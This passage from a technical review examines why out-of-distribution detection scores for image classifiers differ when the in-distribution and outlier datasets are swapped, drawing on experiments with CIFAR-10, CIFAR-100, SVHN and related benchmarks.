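The gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 isn't an artefact of older methods. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, compared 23 detectors on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on each dataset. Here are eight of them:

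| Detector | What it scores | CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Top softmax probability | 87.2% | 78.5% | +8.7 |
| Energy | All logits combined | 86.2% | 79.2% | +7.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to similar training images | 89.9% | 78.0% | +11.9 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest class mean | 83.6% | 56.0% | +27.6 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, minus a distance that ignores classes | 88.8% | 77.8% | +11.0 |
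| PRISM | Features from several layers | 88.4% | 70.6% | +17.8 |
| Residual | Features outside the main directions of ID variation | 80.4% | 44.6% | +35.9 |
| ASH-b | Logits after removing many activations | 73.7% | 76.5% | −2.8 |

CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 has the higher AUROC for 21 of the 23 detectors, and the median gap is 9.5 points. The two exceptions, both versions of ASH, have small negative gaps because they do unusually badly with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The best detector in the reverse direction gets 79.3%, which is lower than 21 of the 23 results for CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100.

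MSP has almost the same gap here as it did in 2021, although the network is different. The Mahalanobis gap is nearly twice as large as in Tajwar and colleagues' results, mainly because the score for CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 is 19 points lower. So the size of the Mahalanobis gap must depend on more than the method and the two datasets.

Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the mean of the whole training set, which reduces the influence of variation that has little to do with the classes. This raises the AUROC by 21.8 points for CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10, but by only 5.2 points for CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100. Much of the plain Mahalanobis score's weakness on CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come from variation shared by all the classes, which may help explain the extra gap.

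Krumpl and colleagues also tested both classifiers on seven other outlier sets, so we can change the ID dataset while keeping the outliers fixed. MSP is worse with the CIFAR-100 classifier on six of the seven, by 6.7 to 17.4 points. On five, including handwritten digits and textures, the drop is larger than the 8.7-point gap from swapping the two CIFAR datasets. The CIFAR-100 classifier is therefore worse even at detecting some outliers that look nothing like its classes.

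### A tenth of the training data

Tajwar and colleagues repeated their experiment with the first 10% of the training images in each class and the same test images. This changed the gaps considerably:

| A→B | Score | A→B | B→A | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | MSP | 77.8% | 61.0% | +16.8 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 72.7% | 55.3% | +17.4 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | MSP | 60.5% | 92.4% | −31.9 |
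| CIFAR-10→SVHN | Mahalanobis | 89.7% | 92.4% | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | MSP | 55.8% | 92.1% | −36.3 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | Mahalanobis | 82.3% | 92.1% | −9.8 |

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the MSP gap grows from half a point to almost 32 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from CIFAR-10→SVHN, which falls by 34.5 points, while the reverse direction falls by 3.1. A tester who ran only the full-data experiment would have no reason to suspect that the pair was so sensitive to direction.

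The Mahalanobis score uses the same trained network as MSP and still gets 89.7% on CIFAR-10→SVHN, so the network's features separate house numbers from animals and vehicles quite well. The last layer loses this information when it turns the features into class probabilities, because the classifier is often just as confident about house numbers as about its own test images.

With less data, the Mahalanobis score loses 17.0 points on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100, compared with 8.9 for MSP, so less data doesn't favour it in general. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. The matrix covers 512 ResNet-34 features and so has about 131,000 distinct entries, but the reduced CIFAR-10 training set has only 5,000 images. Estimation error apparently matters more for outliers that resemble the ID classes than for house numbers.

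How much MSP degrades also depends on the outliers. On CIFAR-10→CelebA, its AUROC rises slightly, from 74.3% to 75.4%. Too little data is therefore only a partial explanation for the drop on SVHN.

The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the amount of data either. Tajwar and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through the small datasets and 200 through the full ones, so the networks with less data were trained on each image five times as often, but on half as many images in total, counting repeats. This difference in training could explain some of the change.

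### Does test accuracy explain the gap?

The simplest explanation for the MSP gaps is the one that Lee and colleagues' 2017 results suggested: some datasets are harder to classify, which lowers the classifier's confidence in its own test images. Putting the test accuracies beside the MSP gaps gives some support to this idea:

| A→B | Training data | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy difference | MSP gap |
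|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 100% | 95.75% | 79.26% | +16.5 | +8.6 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 100% | 95.75% | 96.12% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 100% | 79.26% | 96.12% | −16.9 | −14.3 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 10% | 82.21% | 37.37% | +44.8 | +16.8 |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 10% | 82.21% | 91.95% | −9.7 | −31.9 |
| CIFAR-100→SVHN | 10% | 37.37% | 91.95% | −54.6 | −36.3 |

In all six rows, the direction with the more accurate classifier has the higher AUROC. But a larger accuracy difference doesn't always come with a larger AUROC gap. An accuracy difference of 9.7 points comes with an AUROC gap of 31.9, while a difference of 44.8 points comes with a gap of 16.8.

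We can work out how much of a gap could come from the share of misclassified images alone. If $q$ is the test accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = q \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-q) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two terms compare the outliers with correctly and incorrectly classified ID images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured both terms for 56 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. The average for MSP was 90.7% on correctly classified images and 67.7% on misclassified ones, a difference of 23 points.

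If the same values held for the CIFAR datasets, an accuracy difference of 16.5 points would produce a gap of about 3.8 points, but the actual gap is 8.6 points. The 3.8-point estimate is rough because the ImageNet values could be quite wrong for smaller datasets.

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN with a tenth of the data, we can limit how much of the gap the share of errors explains without using the ImageNet values. Even if every correctly classified image ranked above all outliers and every misclassified image ranked below them, in both directions, the accuracy difference of 9.7 points would produce a gap of only 9.7 points. At least 22 of the 31.9 points must come from something else, such as the CIFAR-10 classifier's high confidence on images of house numbers.

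Results for GRAM, a detector that compares correlations between features at several depths of the network, give another reason to doubt the explanation. In the ImageNet study by Krumpl and colleagues, GRAM scored 89.7% on both correctly and incorrectly classified images, so classification errors don't affect it. Yet in the comparison of 23 detectors, it has a gap of 9.2 points between the two CIFAR datasets, slightly larger than MSP's.

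Tajwar and colleagues also studied how detection changes as training makes a classifier more accurate on the same ID dataset. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 for 50 to 500 epochs, or passes through the data. Accuracy kept improving, but the AUROC on CIFAR-10→SVHN seemed to fall after 200 epochs. The AUROC also varied much more between runs than accuracy did.

In a larger test, Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on the 56 ImageNet classifiers with eight outlier sets. The classifiers all use the ResNet-50 architecture and differ only in how they were trained. Up to the standard model's accuracy of 76.19%, more accurate classifiers tended to detect outliers better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08, so detection tended to get slightly worse as accuracy rose.

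Many of the most accurate classifiers used techniques such as MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. Krumpl and colleagues found that these techniques can narrow the range of the top logits and make ID images and outliers overlap more. The result also depends on the detector. The early rise is steep for MSP but modest for nearest neighbours. The particular combination of classifier and detector explains 21% of the variation in AUROC.

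*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) reports a related pattern in which accuracy and detection performance rise together on small datasets but move in opposite directions on large ones.

None of these experiments swaps the datasets, so they can't directly explain a directional gap. They do show that raising accuracy doesn't reliably improve detection. For small datasets like the ones in the table, accuracy is a reasonable guide to which direction will do worse, but it predicts the size of the gap poorly.

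### The number and closeness of the classes

CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which lowers typical MSP values. If the top logit leads all the others by 4, MSP is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-4}}$$

When the largest logit leads each of the others by 4, the highest softmax probability is 85.8% with ten classes and 35.5% with a hundred. This drop alone doesn't change the AUROC, because an image with a larger lead still gets a higher score.

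More classes could still make detection worse, because an outlier has more chances to fit one of them. If each class had a 1% chance of matching a given outlier by accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one match would be 9.6% with ten classes and 63.4% with a hundred. Real classes are far from independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

The gap can be large even when the two datasets have the same number of classes. CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten, and they produce the 31.9-point gap with less training data.

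The classes in the two CIFAR datasets also aren't equally close in both directions. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this with the confusion log probability (CLP). They trained five classifiers on both datasets together, with all 110 classes as possible answers. CLP is the logarithm of the average probability that these classifiers give to the ID classes when they see outliers:

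$$\text{CLP} = \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k \in \text{ID classes}} \hat p(k \mid x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are test images from the OOD dataset. Winkens and colleagues calculated the value separately for each outlier class. The table converts their results back into probabilities:

| Direction | Least confusing outlier class | Most confusing outlier class |
|---|---|---|
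| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 0.06% | 45% |
| CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 0.0006% | 0.05% |

When CIFAR-100 supplies the outliers, most are easy to detect and a few are very hard. A CIFAR-10 classifier's training data contains nothing like an orange, but it does include trucks, so the classifier will probably accept a pickup truck. When CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, all ten classes are moderately hard to detect. Winkens and colleagues accordingly call CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 near OOD, but describe CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 as a mixture of near and far.

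They point out that CLP is asymmetric. However, for the average over a whole dataset, much of the asymmetry would disappear with an ideal classifier. If the training set contains equally many images from A and B, such a classifier gives A a probability of $p_A(x)/(p_A(x)+p_B(x))$. The average over outliers from B is then

$$\int p_B(x)\,\frac{p_A(x)}{p_A(x)+p_B(x)}\,dx$$

Swapping A and B does not change this integral. The two CIFAR datasets have the same number of training images, so their average confusion should be about equal in both directions. The two directions differ in how the confusion is spread over the classes.

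This spread may explain why the easier direction for MSP depends on the metric in Tajwar and colleagues' tables. CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 is harder by AUROC, which is 8.6 points lower than in the reverse direction. But it is easier by FNR@95, the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the outliers. That share is 64.5% on CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 and 68.9% in reverse.

To catch 95% of the CIFAR-100 test images, the detector can miss only 500, the number in five classes. Winkens and colleagues found pickup trucks, buses and streetcars among the images their own CIFAR-10 detector was most likely to accept. A few such classes could push the threshold so high that most CIFAR-10 images fall below it, with only a small effect on the AUROC. The Mahalanobis score doesn't show the same reversal, with an FNR@95 of 39.8% on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 and 71.2% in the other direction.

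### Features that training discards

A classifier only has to learn the features that distinguish its own classes, so it may ignore the ones that would identify an outlier. Winkens and colleagues illustrate this with two classes in the plane that differ only in the horizontal coordinate. An ordinary classifier learns to ignore the vertical coordinate, so outliers that differ vertically are hard to detect (AUROC 67%).

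One remedy is contrastive training, which makes the features of two altered versions of the same image more alike and pushes the features of different images apart. The network then has to distinguish between images even within a class. In the example with two classes, this raises the AUROC to 100%.

For real images, they trained a wide ResNet-50 with and without contrastive training. They also tested label smoothing, which trains the classifier to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct class and tends to make each class cluster more tightly. Their score resembles the Mahalanobis score but uses a separate covariance matrix for each class.

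| Training | CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100→CIFAR-10 | Directional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1% | 63.9% | +17.2 |
| Label smoothing | 90.8% | 74.1% | +16.7 |
| Contrastive | 90.9% | 72.1% | +18.8 |
| Both | 92.9% | 78.3% | +14.6 |

The combination improves CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 by 11.8 points and the reverse by 14.4, so the gap between the two directions narrows by only 2.6 points. Contrastive training alone widens the gap slightly. Discarded features seem to be a serious problem in both directions, but they explain little of the gap.

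This isn't surprising, since the idea doesn't clearly predict which direction should do worse. A network trained to distinguish a hundred classes presumably discards less information than one trained to distinguish ten, which would give CIFAR-100 the advantage, but the results favor CIFAR-10.

Separate covariance matrices may add to the gap. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10, and the features consist of 6,144 numbers. Estimating how these numbers vary together within one class is therefore much harder for CIFAR-100. This can't explain the gap for MSP, which doesn't use a covariance matrix.

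### Does pretraining remove the gap?

Winkens and colleagues trained their network contrastively for a long time before adding the class labels, but they used only images from the ID dataset. Features learned from a larger outside dataset might behave differently, because they don't depend on how much a network can learn from CIFAR-100 or SVHN.

Kim and Yoon's similarity score, which relies on a frozen ImageNet classifier, has a gap of −4.6 points on CIFAR-100→SVHN. That is about a third of the gap that Tajwar and colleagues found for MSP on the same pair. The network and the scoring method both differ, so pretraining may not fully explain the smaller gap.

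Frozen features don't guarantee a small gap, though, as Rouzoumka and colleagues' diffusion models showed on CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

A detector built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, can work without ID images. The tester lists the ID class names, and the detector measures how well an image matches each one. Swapping the datasets then changes only the detector's list of names, so a gap between the two directions cannot come from the amount of ID training data or from features discarded during ID training.

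It doesn't force the two AUROCs to be equal. Let $m_A(x)$ be the similarity between image $x$ and the best-matching class name in A, and use this as the score. Suppose one image from each dataset has these similarities:

| Image | $m_A$ | $m_B$ | $m_A - m_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, from A | 0.30 | 0.29 | +0.01 |
| $b$, from B | 0.26 | 0.27 | −0.01 |

For A→B, the detector correctly ranks $a$ above $b$, because 0.30 is higher than 0.26. For B→A, it wrongly ranks $a$ above $b$ again, because 0.29 is higher than 0.27, even though each image matches its own dataset's names best. Image $a$ might be clearer, so that it matches most names better.

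If the detector used $m_A(x) - m_B(x)$ instead, it would rank this pair correctly in both directions. Swapping the datasets would only reverse the sign of the score, so the AUROC would be the same both ways for any pair of datasets, by the argument for known distributions. But the tester would have to know the names of the outlier classes in advance, so this score is unsuitable when the outliers are meant to be unknown.

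## Which dataset pairs give a fair comparison in both directions?

No commonly swapped pair is fair in every respect. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same source, format and size, but some classes in one are nearly the same as classes in the other. CIFAR-10 and SVHN share no classes, but SVHN's official test images are simpler than its training images, and a simple measure of smoothness separates the two datasets fairly well. Problems like these can make scores differ between the two directions for reasons that have little to do with the detector.

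### Shared classes

Outlier datasets often contain images that belong to the ID classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, counted such images in several popular outlier sets. They first picked out whole classes that match an ID class, then looked for matching objects in the remaining images.

| Outlier set | Test images | With CIFAR-10 content | With CIFAR-100 content |
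|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet (objects) | 10,000 | 1,207 (12.1%) | 2,502 (25.0%) |
| LSUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 2 (0.02%) | 2,429 (24.3%) |
| Places365 (scenes) | 36,500 | 1,305 (3.6%) | 2,727 (7.5%) |

For example, Tiny-ImageNet has three classes of cat and six breeds of dog, while CIFAR-10 has one class for cats and one for dogs. A detector fitted to CIFAR-10 should accept a photograph of a Chihuahua, but the usual test counts accepting it as an error. The paper's introduction gives the overlap with CIFAR-10 as around 15%, which doesn't match the count of 1,207.

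Yang and colleagues moved the matching images to the ID side and tested three existing detectors again. These are the results for CIFAR-10→Tiny-ImageNet:

| Detector | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.46% | 55.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% |
| Energy | 1.56% | 50.6% | 99.5% | 90.4% |
| Maximum classifier discrepancy | 0.01% | 68.6% | 99.9% | 88.9% |

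The new labels alone could explain most of the rise in FPR95. The ID test set now has 11,207 images, so a detector that accepts 95% of them must accept at least 647 of the 1,207 that came from Tiny-ImageNet. If it can't distinguish these from the other Tiny-ImageNet images, it will also accept about 54% of the outliers.

This explanation cannot account for the full drop in AUROC. If ODIN ranked the moved images at random among the remaining outliers, its AUROC would be about 94.4%. Even if it ranked all of them below every outlier, its AUROC would be about 89.0%, slightly above the measured 88.8%. Something else about the images must have changed. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022) mentions that the new benchmark also removes traces of resizing.

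*In or Out?* (2023) finds, on a different set of benchmarks, that many detectors for ImageNet work better than previously thought, because ID objects in the outlier sets had inflated the number of missed outliers. This is compatible with the previous result, although the two seem opposed. If an outlier set wrongly includes a dog image, a detector that relies on image content scores lower for accepting it, while one that relies on how the dataset's files were prepared scores higher for rejecting it.

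Tajwar and colleagues left out two possible tests because of shared classes. CIFAR-10 shares nine of its ten classes with STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images. CIFAR-100 has a group of classes for people, whose images resemble the faces in CelebA. The researchers kept the tests with Tiny-ImageNet because they considered the overlap small and earlier papers had used the same pairs. However, Yang and colleagues counted CIFAR-100 content in a quarter of the Tiny-ImageNet outliers.

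Comparing class names doesn't find every overlap. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives the example of "lakeside", an ImageNet class, and "basin", an outlier class in another benchmark. The two are far apart in the label hierarchy, but many of their images are interchangeable. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues treat them as fully disjoint, so even their cleaned benchmark counts a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 as an outlier for a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has a truck class.

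### Overlap in one direction

The amount of overlap can depend on which dataset is ID. To see how much this matters, imagine a detector that recognises content perfectly. It gives the same high score to every image that belongs to an ID class and a low score to everything else. Let $\omega_B$ be the share of B's test images that belong to A's classes, and $\omega_A$ the share of A's test images that belong to B's classes. Counting ties as half, we get

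$$\text{AUROC}(A \to B) = 1 - \frac{\omega_B}{2}, \qquad \text{directional gap} = \frac{\omega_A - \omega_B}{2}$$

The gap between the scores in the two directions is largest when one dataset's classes contain the other's. For example, if every CelebA face belongs to CIFAR-100's group for people, then all of CelebA falls within five of CIFAR-100's hundred classes.

| Direction | Outliers that belong to an ID class | AUROC of the perfect content detector |
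|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100→CelebA | 100% | 50% |
| CelebA→CIFAR-100 | 5% | 97.5% |

The detector makes no mistakes about content, yet its AUROC differs by 47.5 points between the two directions. A detector with access to both distributions could reach at least 97.5% in both directions, since the best achievable AUROC is the same in each. But in CIFAR-100→CelebA, it would have to reject faces, even though the ID dataset, CIFAR-100, also contains them.

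Cats and dogs are a less extreme case. Every Chihuahua in Tiny-ImageNet is a dog, so it belongs to a CIFAR-10 class. After a swap, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a beagle matches none of Tiny-ImageNet's six dog breeds, though it closely resembles them. *ImageNet-OOD* points out that it's unclear whether a broad class such as "cat" should count as OOD for a classifier that knows only particular kinds of cat. The tester has to decide this before the swap, because the answer changes which images are outliers.

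Overlap also complicates comparisons that change the ID dataset but keep the outliers fixed. With Tiny-ImageNet as the outlier set, the perfect content detector would get 94.0% when CIFAR-10 is ID and 87.5% when CIFAR-100 is. Overlap could partly explain why CIFAR-100 classifiers do worse on some outlier sets, but not on house numbers or textures, where Yang and colleagues found no overlap.

Researchers can check for this problem by estimating $\omega_A$ and $\omega_B$ separately, comparing a sample of images from each dataset against the other's class list. Cleaning the files once isn't enough, because images that don't overlap with one class list may overlap with another. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) excludes 1,305 images from its far-OOD sets, the same number that Yang and colleagues found in Places365 for CIFAR-10. It describes the far-OOD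 sets for CIFAR-100 as identical to these. If the files are the same, at least 1,422 images with CIFAR-100 content remain.

### SVHN's training and test images

An OOD test assumes that the ID test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that this isn't true of SVHN. They compared sets of 10,000 images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets are in the mean and covariance of their features in an ImageNet classifier. They repeated this with five random selections of images.

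| Comparison | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN-Remix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images with other training images | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Training images with test images | 16.7 | 5.2 | 3.3 |

If both splits came from the same distribution, the distances in the two rows would be about equal, as they are for CIFAR-10. For SVHN, the second is five times the first.

The mismatch also affects likelihoods. Xiao and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a VAE on the SVHN training images, and both gave clearly higher likelihoods to the test images than to the training images. Normally, the training images would get slightly higher likelihoods. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the test set covers only part of the training distribution and has a larger share of easy images. The mismatch barely changed a classifier's loss, which may be why nobody had noticed it.

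SVHN-Remix pools SVHN's training and test sets, shuffles the images and divides them again, keeping each set's original size and number of images per class. This removes the FID mismatch between the two sets, and the training images then have slightly higher likelihood than the test images. The list of which images go in each set is public, so other researchers can use the same split.

Differences between SVHN's training and test images matter most when SVHN is the in-distribution (ID) dataset. For SVHN→CIFAR-10, the detector is trained on the SVHN training images and then has to accept the SVHN test images. If the score is plain likelihood, the easier test images get higher scores, which makes the detector look better. A two-sided test that flags unusually high likelihoods could instead reject them. CIFAR-10→SVHN doesn't use the SVHN training images, so the test images don't have to match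 them.

The choice of SVHN images can still affect CIFAR-10→SVHN, because simpler outliers probably make the likelihood inversion worse. The official split may therefore exaggerate the directional gap of likelihood models by shifting the scores in both directions. Xiao and colleagues didn't run any OOD tests, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it can account for only a small part of the gaps of over 90 points for Glow and similar models, since likelihoods already differ greatly between the two datasets.

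The same check works for any dataset and any detector. Before training, the tester sets aside some training images, then runs the trained detector on them and on the official test images. The AUROC between the two sets should be close to 50%. If it isn't, the detector scores the two splits differently, and part of the OOD result may come from that difference.

### Traces of resizing

Most images are larger than 32×32 pixels, so testers have to shrink them before comparing them with CIFAR-10. The shrinking can leave marks that identify the dataset without any information about its content. *CSI* (2020), which proposes a contrastive detector, demonstrates this with a score that uses no neural network. It measures the roughness of an image by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

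$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\,\text{neighbours}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

The score is high if this value is close to the average for A's training images:

$$s_A(x) = -\big|\text{TV}(x) - \overline{\text{TV}}_A\big|$$

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, it gives these AUROCs:

| Outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LSUN, popular resized version | 95.7% |
| LSUN, resized again | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, popular resized version | 90.5% |
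| ImageNet, resized again | 52.8% |
| SVHN | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1% |

This score beats many neural detectors on the popular LSUN files but does no better than chance on files that were resized more carefully. The new files also contain a different selection of images, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of resizing.

Anirudh and Thiagarajan ran a cleaner experiment. They took the same 10,000 LSUN images and shrank them in several ways. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps some pixels and skips the ones between, which makes the result look jagged. Bilinear resizing blends nearby pixels. The detectors used a ResNet-34 classifier, and the table shows their FPR95:

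| ID dataset | Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | GRAM | 1.8% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 69.0% | 80.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | GRAM | 38.7% | 78.1% |

With CIFAR-10 as ID, GRAM is almost perfect on the jagged images but worse than energy on the others. Results from the jagged images alone would support recommending GRAM, but its advantage there seems to come mainly from detecting the resizing method.

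Resizing could create a directional gap by itself. Likelihood models easily detect rough outliers, as Kim and Yoon's experiment with noisy SVHN images showed. After a swap, the rough images become the ID dataset and the smoother ones become the outliers, and likelihood tends to fail in that case. The gap is only a prediction, because neither *CSI* nor Anirudh and Thiagarajan tested LSUN as the ID dataset. JPEG compression might have a similar effect, but their experiments didn't vary it.

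The flawed files stayed in use for years. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the software library PyTorch-OOD still included them in May 2023. Tajwar and colleagues used them for six of their 16 directed tests, but not for any of the three pairs they ran in both directions.

A tester can run the smoothness score in both directions before trying any real detector. If this score separates the datasets well, a high AUROC from a neural network isn't good evidence that the network is responding to what the images show. The difference in smoothness can be real rather than a result of badly prepared files. For example, SVHN images are smoother than CIFAR-10 images, and no change in resizing would make their statistics match without altering the data.

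### Two classes from the same source

Taking the ID images and the outliers from the same collection avoids most of these problems. *CSI* fits its detector to one CIFAR-10 class at a time and reports an AUROC for each of the other nine classes as outliers. The two classes in each pair have the same image format, source and number of images, so any pair can be compared fairly in both directions.

| A→B | A→B | B→A | Directional gap |
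|---|---|---|---|
| Plane→car | 74.1% | 99.3% | −25.2 |
| Deer→horse | 69.0% | 94.2% | −25.2 |
| Cat→dog | 67.0% | 90.3% | −23.3 |
| Ship→truck | 96.6% | 96.2% | +0.4 |

We calculated the gap for each of the 45 pairs of classes. The median gap is 4.7 points, and ten pairs have gaps above 10 points. A directional gap can therefore be large even without differences in source, format or dataset size. Much of the gap seems to depend on the ID class. The detector fitted to cars gets at least 95% on all nine outlier classes, while the one fitted to cats gets between 67.0% and 92.8%. Cats may vary more in pose and background, but *CSI* doesn't test this.

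*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) offers a similar test without a swap. It consists of 655 images from ImageNet's own validation set that don't belong to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The best of 21 detectors has an FPR95 of 65.0% on them, compared with 12.2% to 18.8% on three outlier sets from which researchers had removed ID objects. This fits the idea that detectors benefit from differences in source. But the 655 images had been given ImageNet labels, so they probably also resemble the ID classes more than most outliers do.

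### Overlap in feature space

Images from different classes can also be so mixed together in the detector's representation that distance from the ID data is little help in detecting outliers. *Testing the Test* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studied this by holding out each class of a dataset in turn as the outliers and fitting detectors to the remaining classes without labels.

To measure the mixing, they find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image and count how many have a different label. The neighbourhood leakage is the average share over all $m$ images:

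$$L_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\#\{\text{neighbours of } x_i \text{ with a different label}\}}{k}$$

It is 0 if every image has only neighbours from its own class. With ten equally large classes and no grouping by class, it would be about 0.9.

Ascárate and colleagues compare this with two measures of detector behavior. The inversion rate is the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 50%. The direction-instability rate measures whether the outliers consistently score on the same side of the normal images. "Direction" here refers to that side, not to which dataset is ID. To calculate this rate, they count the classes with an AUROC clearly above 50% and those clearly below, leaving out any within a small margin. They divide the larger count by the total number of classes and subtract the result from 1. If five of ten classes are above, four are below and one is close to chance,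 the rate is 0.5.

| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Inversion rate | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE code | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE code | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Imagenette | VAE code | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

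The last two columns are averages over three detectors, one based on distance, one on isolation by random splits, and one on local density. On CIFAR-10 pixels, 43% of the results are inverted. Reversing the sign of the score wouldn't help, because it would invert the results for the classes that currently work, and in practice the tester doesn't know which class the outliers will come from.

Leakage separates Fashion-MNIST from the two harder datasets, but it explains less within a dataset. Fashion-MNIST has almost the same leakage in both representations, yet its inversion rate rises from 0.03 in one to 0.23 in the other. The six rows also form only two clusters, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

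Ascárate and colleagues show that changing the outliers can invert a score, but they don't test whether swapping the datasets can. They never swap whole datasets, or fit a detector to the single class and use the other nine as outliers. A tester could still apply the same index to a reversible pair by labelling every image with its dataset instead of its class.

This would show how much the two datasets mix, but probably not which direction will do worse. The expected leakage is the same for A's images as for B's when there are equally many of each and enough that the neighbours are very close, because it then equals the average confusion of the ideal classifier in the previous section. For the one-dimensional Gaussian pair with $\sigma = 0.1$, it is about 0.16 for both datasets, compared with 0.5 for complete mixing. Yet likelihood gets 6.3% in one direction and 93.7% in the other, so low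 leakage doesn't rule out a large directional gap.

### Is "near" the same in both directions?

Many papers describe outlier sets as near or far. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues object in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these terms have no clear definition, because no measure of nearness is independent of the model. In practice, "near" often just means that detectors do badly. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* states that its near and far groups for ImageNet reflect how hard the outliers are to detect. Nearness defined this way can't explain why one direction is harder than the other.

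Mukhoti and colleagues propose separating how an image looks from what it shows. Near outliers look like the ID images but show something else, while far outliers differ in both respects. To compare appearance, they use LPIPS, which measures the difference between two images' features in several layers of a pretrained network. To compare content, they train $T$ networks on the ID dataset and measure how much their predictions disagree:

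$$\text{MI}(x) = H\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big[p_t(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of a prediction. If one network is certain that an image shows a cat and another is certain that it shows a dog, their average prediction is evenly split and MI is 0.69. If both networks are equally undecided, they agree, so MI is zero. Mukhoti and colleagues treat high disagreement as a sign that the image belongs to none of the ID classes.

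The LPIPS part is symmetric, since exchanging two images doesn't change the difference between their features. The MI part isn't symmetric, because after a swap the tester has to train new networks on the other dataset, and their predictions may differ more or less on A's images than the old networks' predictions did on B's. Mukhoti and colleagues also accept generated images with MI between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10, but between 0.4 and 0.8 for CIFAR-100. The measure also depends on which networks are in the ensemble.

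Mukhoti and colleagues use these measures to generate near outliers from the ID dataset instead of looking for an existing dataset. Nearly all the detectors they tested did worse on the generated images than on the usual outliers. But the images belong to no known class, so a tester can't train a classifier on them and run the reverse test. Mukhoti and colleagues check the appearance of the images with FID, which gives a pair of datasets the same value in both directions, so it can't predict which direction will score higher.

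*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead measures nearness with CLIP features, which do not change with the ID dataset. It combines two distances between whole distributions with two measures that take the classes into account, then sorts the outlier sets for each ID dataset into near, mid and far groups. The measures do not depend on the detector under test, but the groups still depend on the ID dataset and on the other outlier sets in the comparison. A pair could therefore count as near in one direction and mid in the other.

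## What does a table with only one direction leave out?

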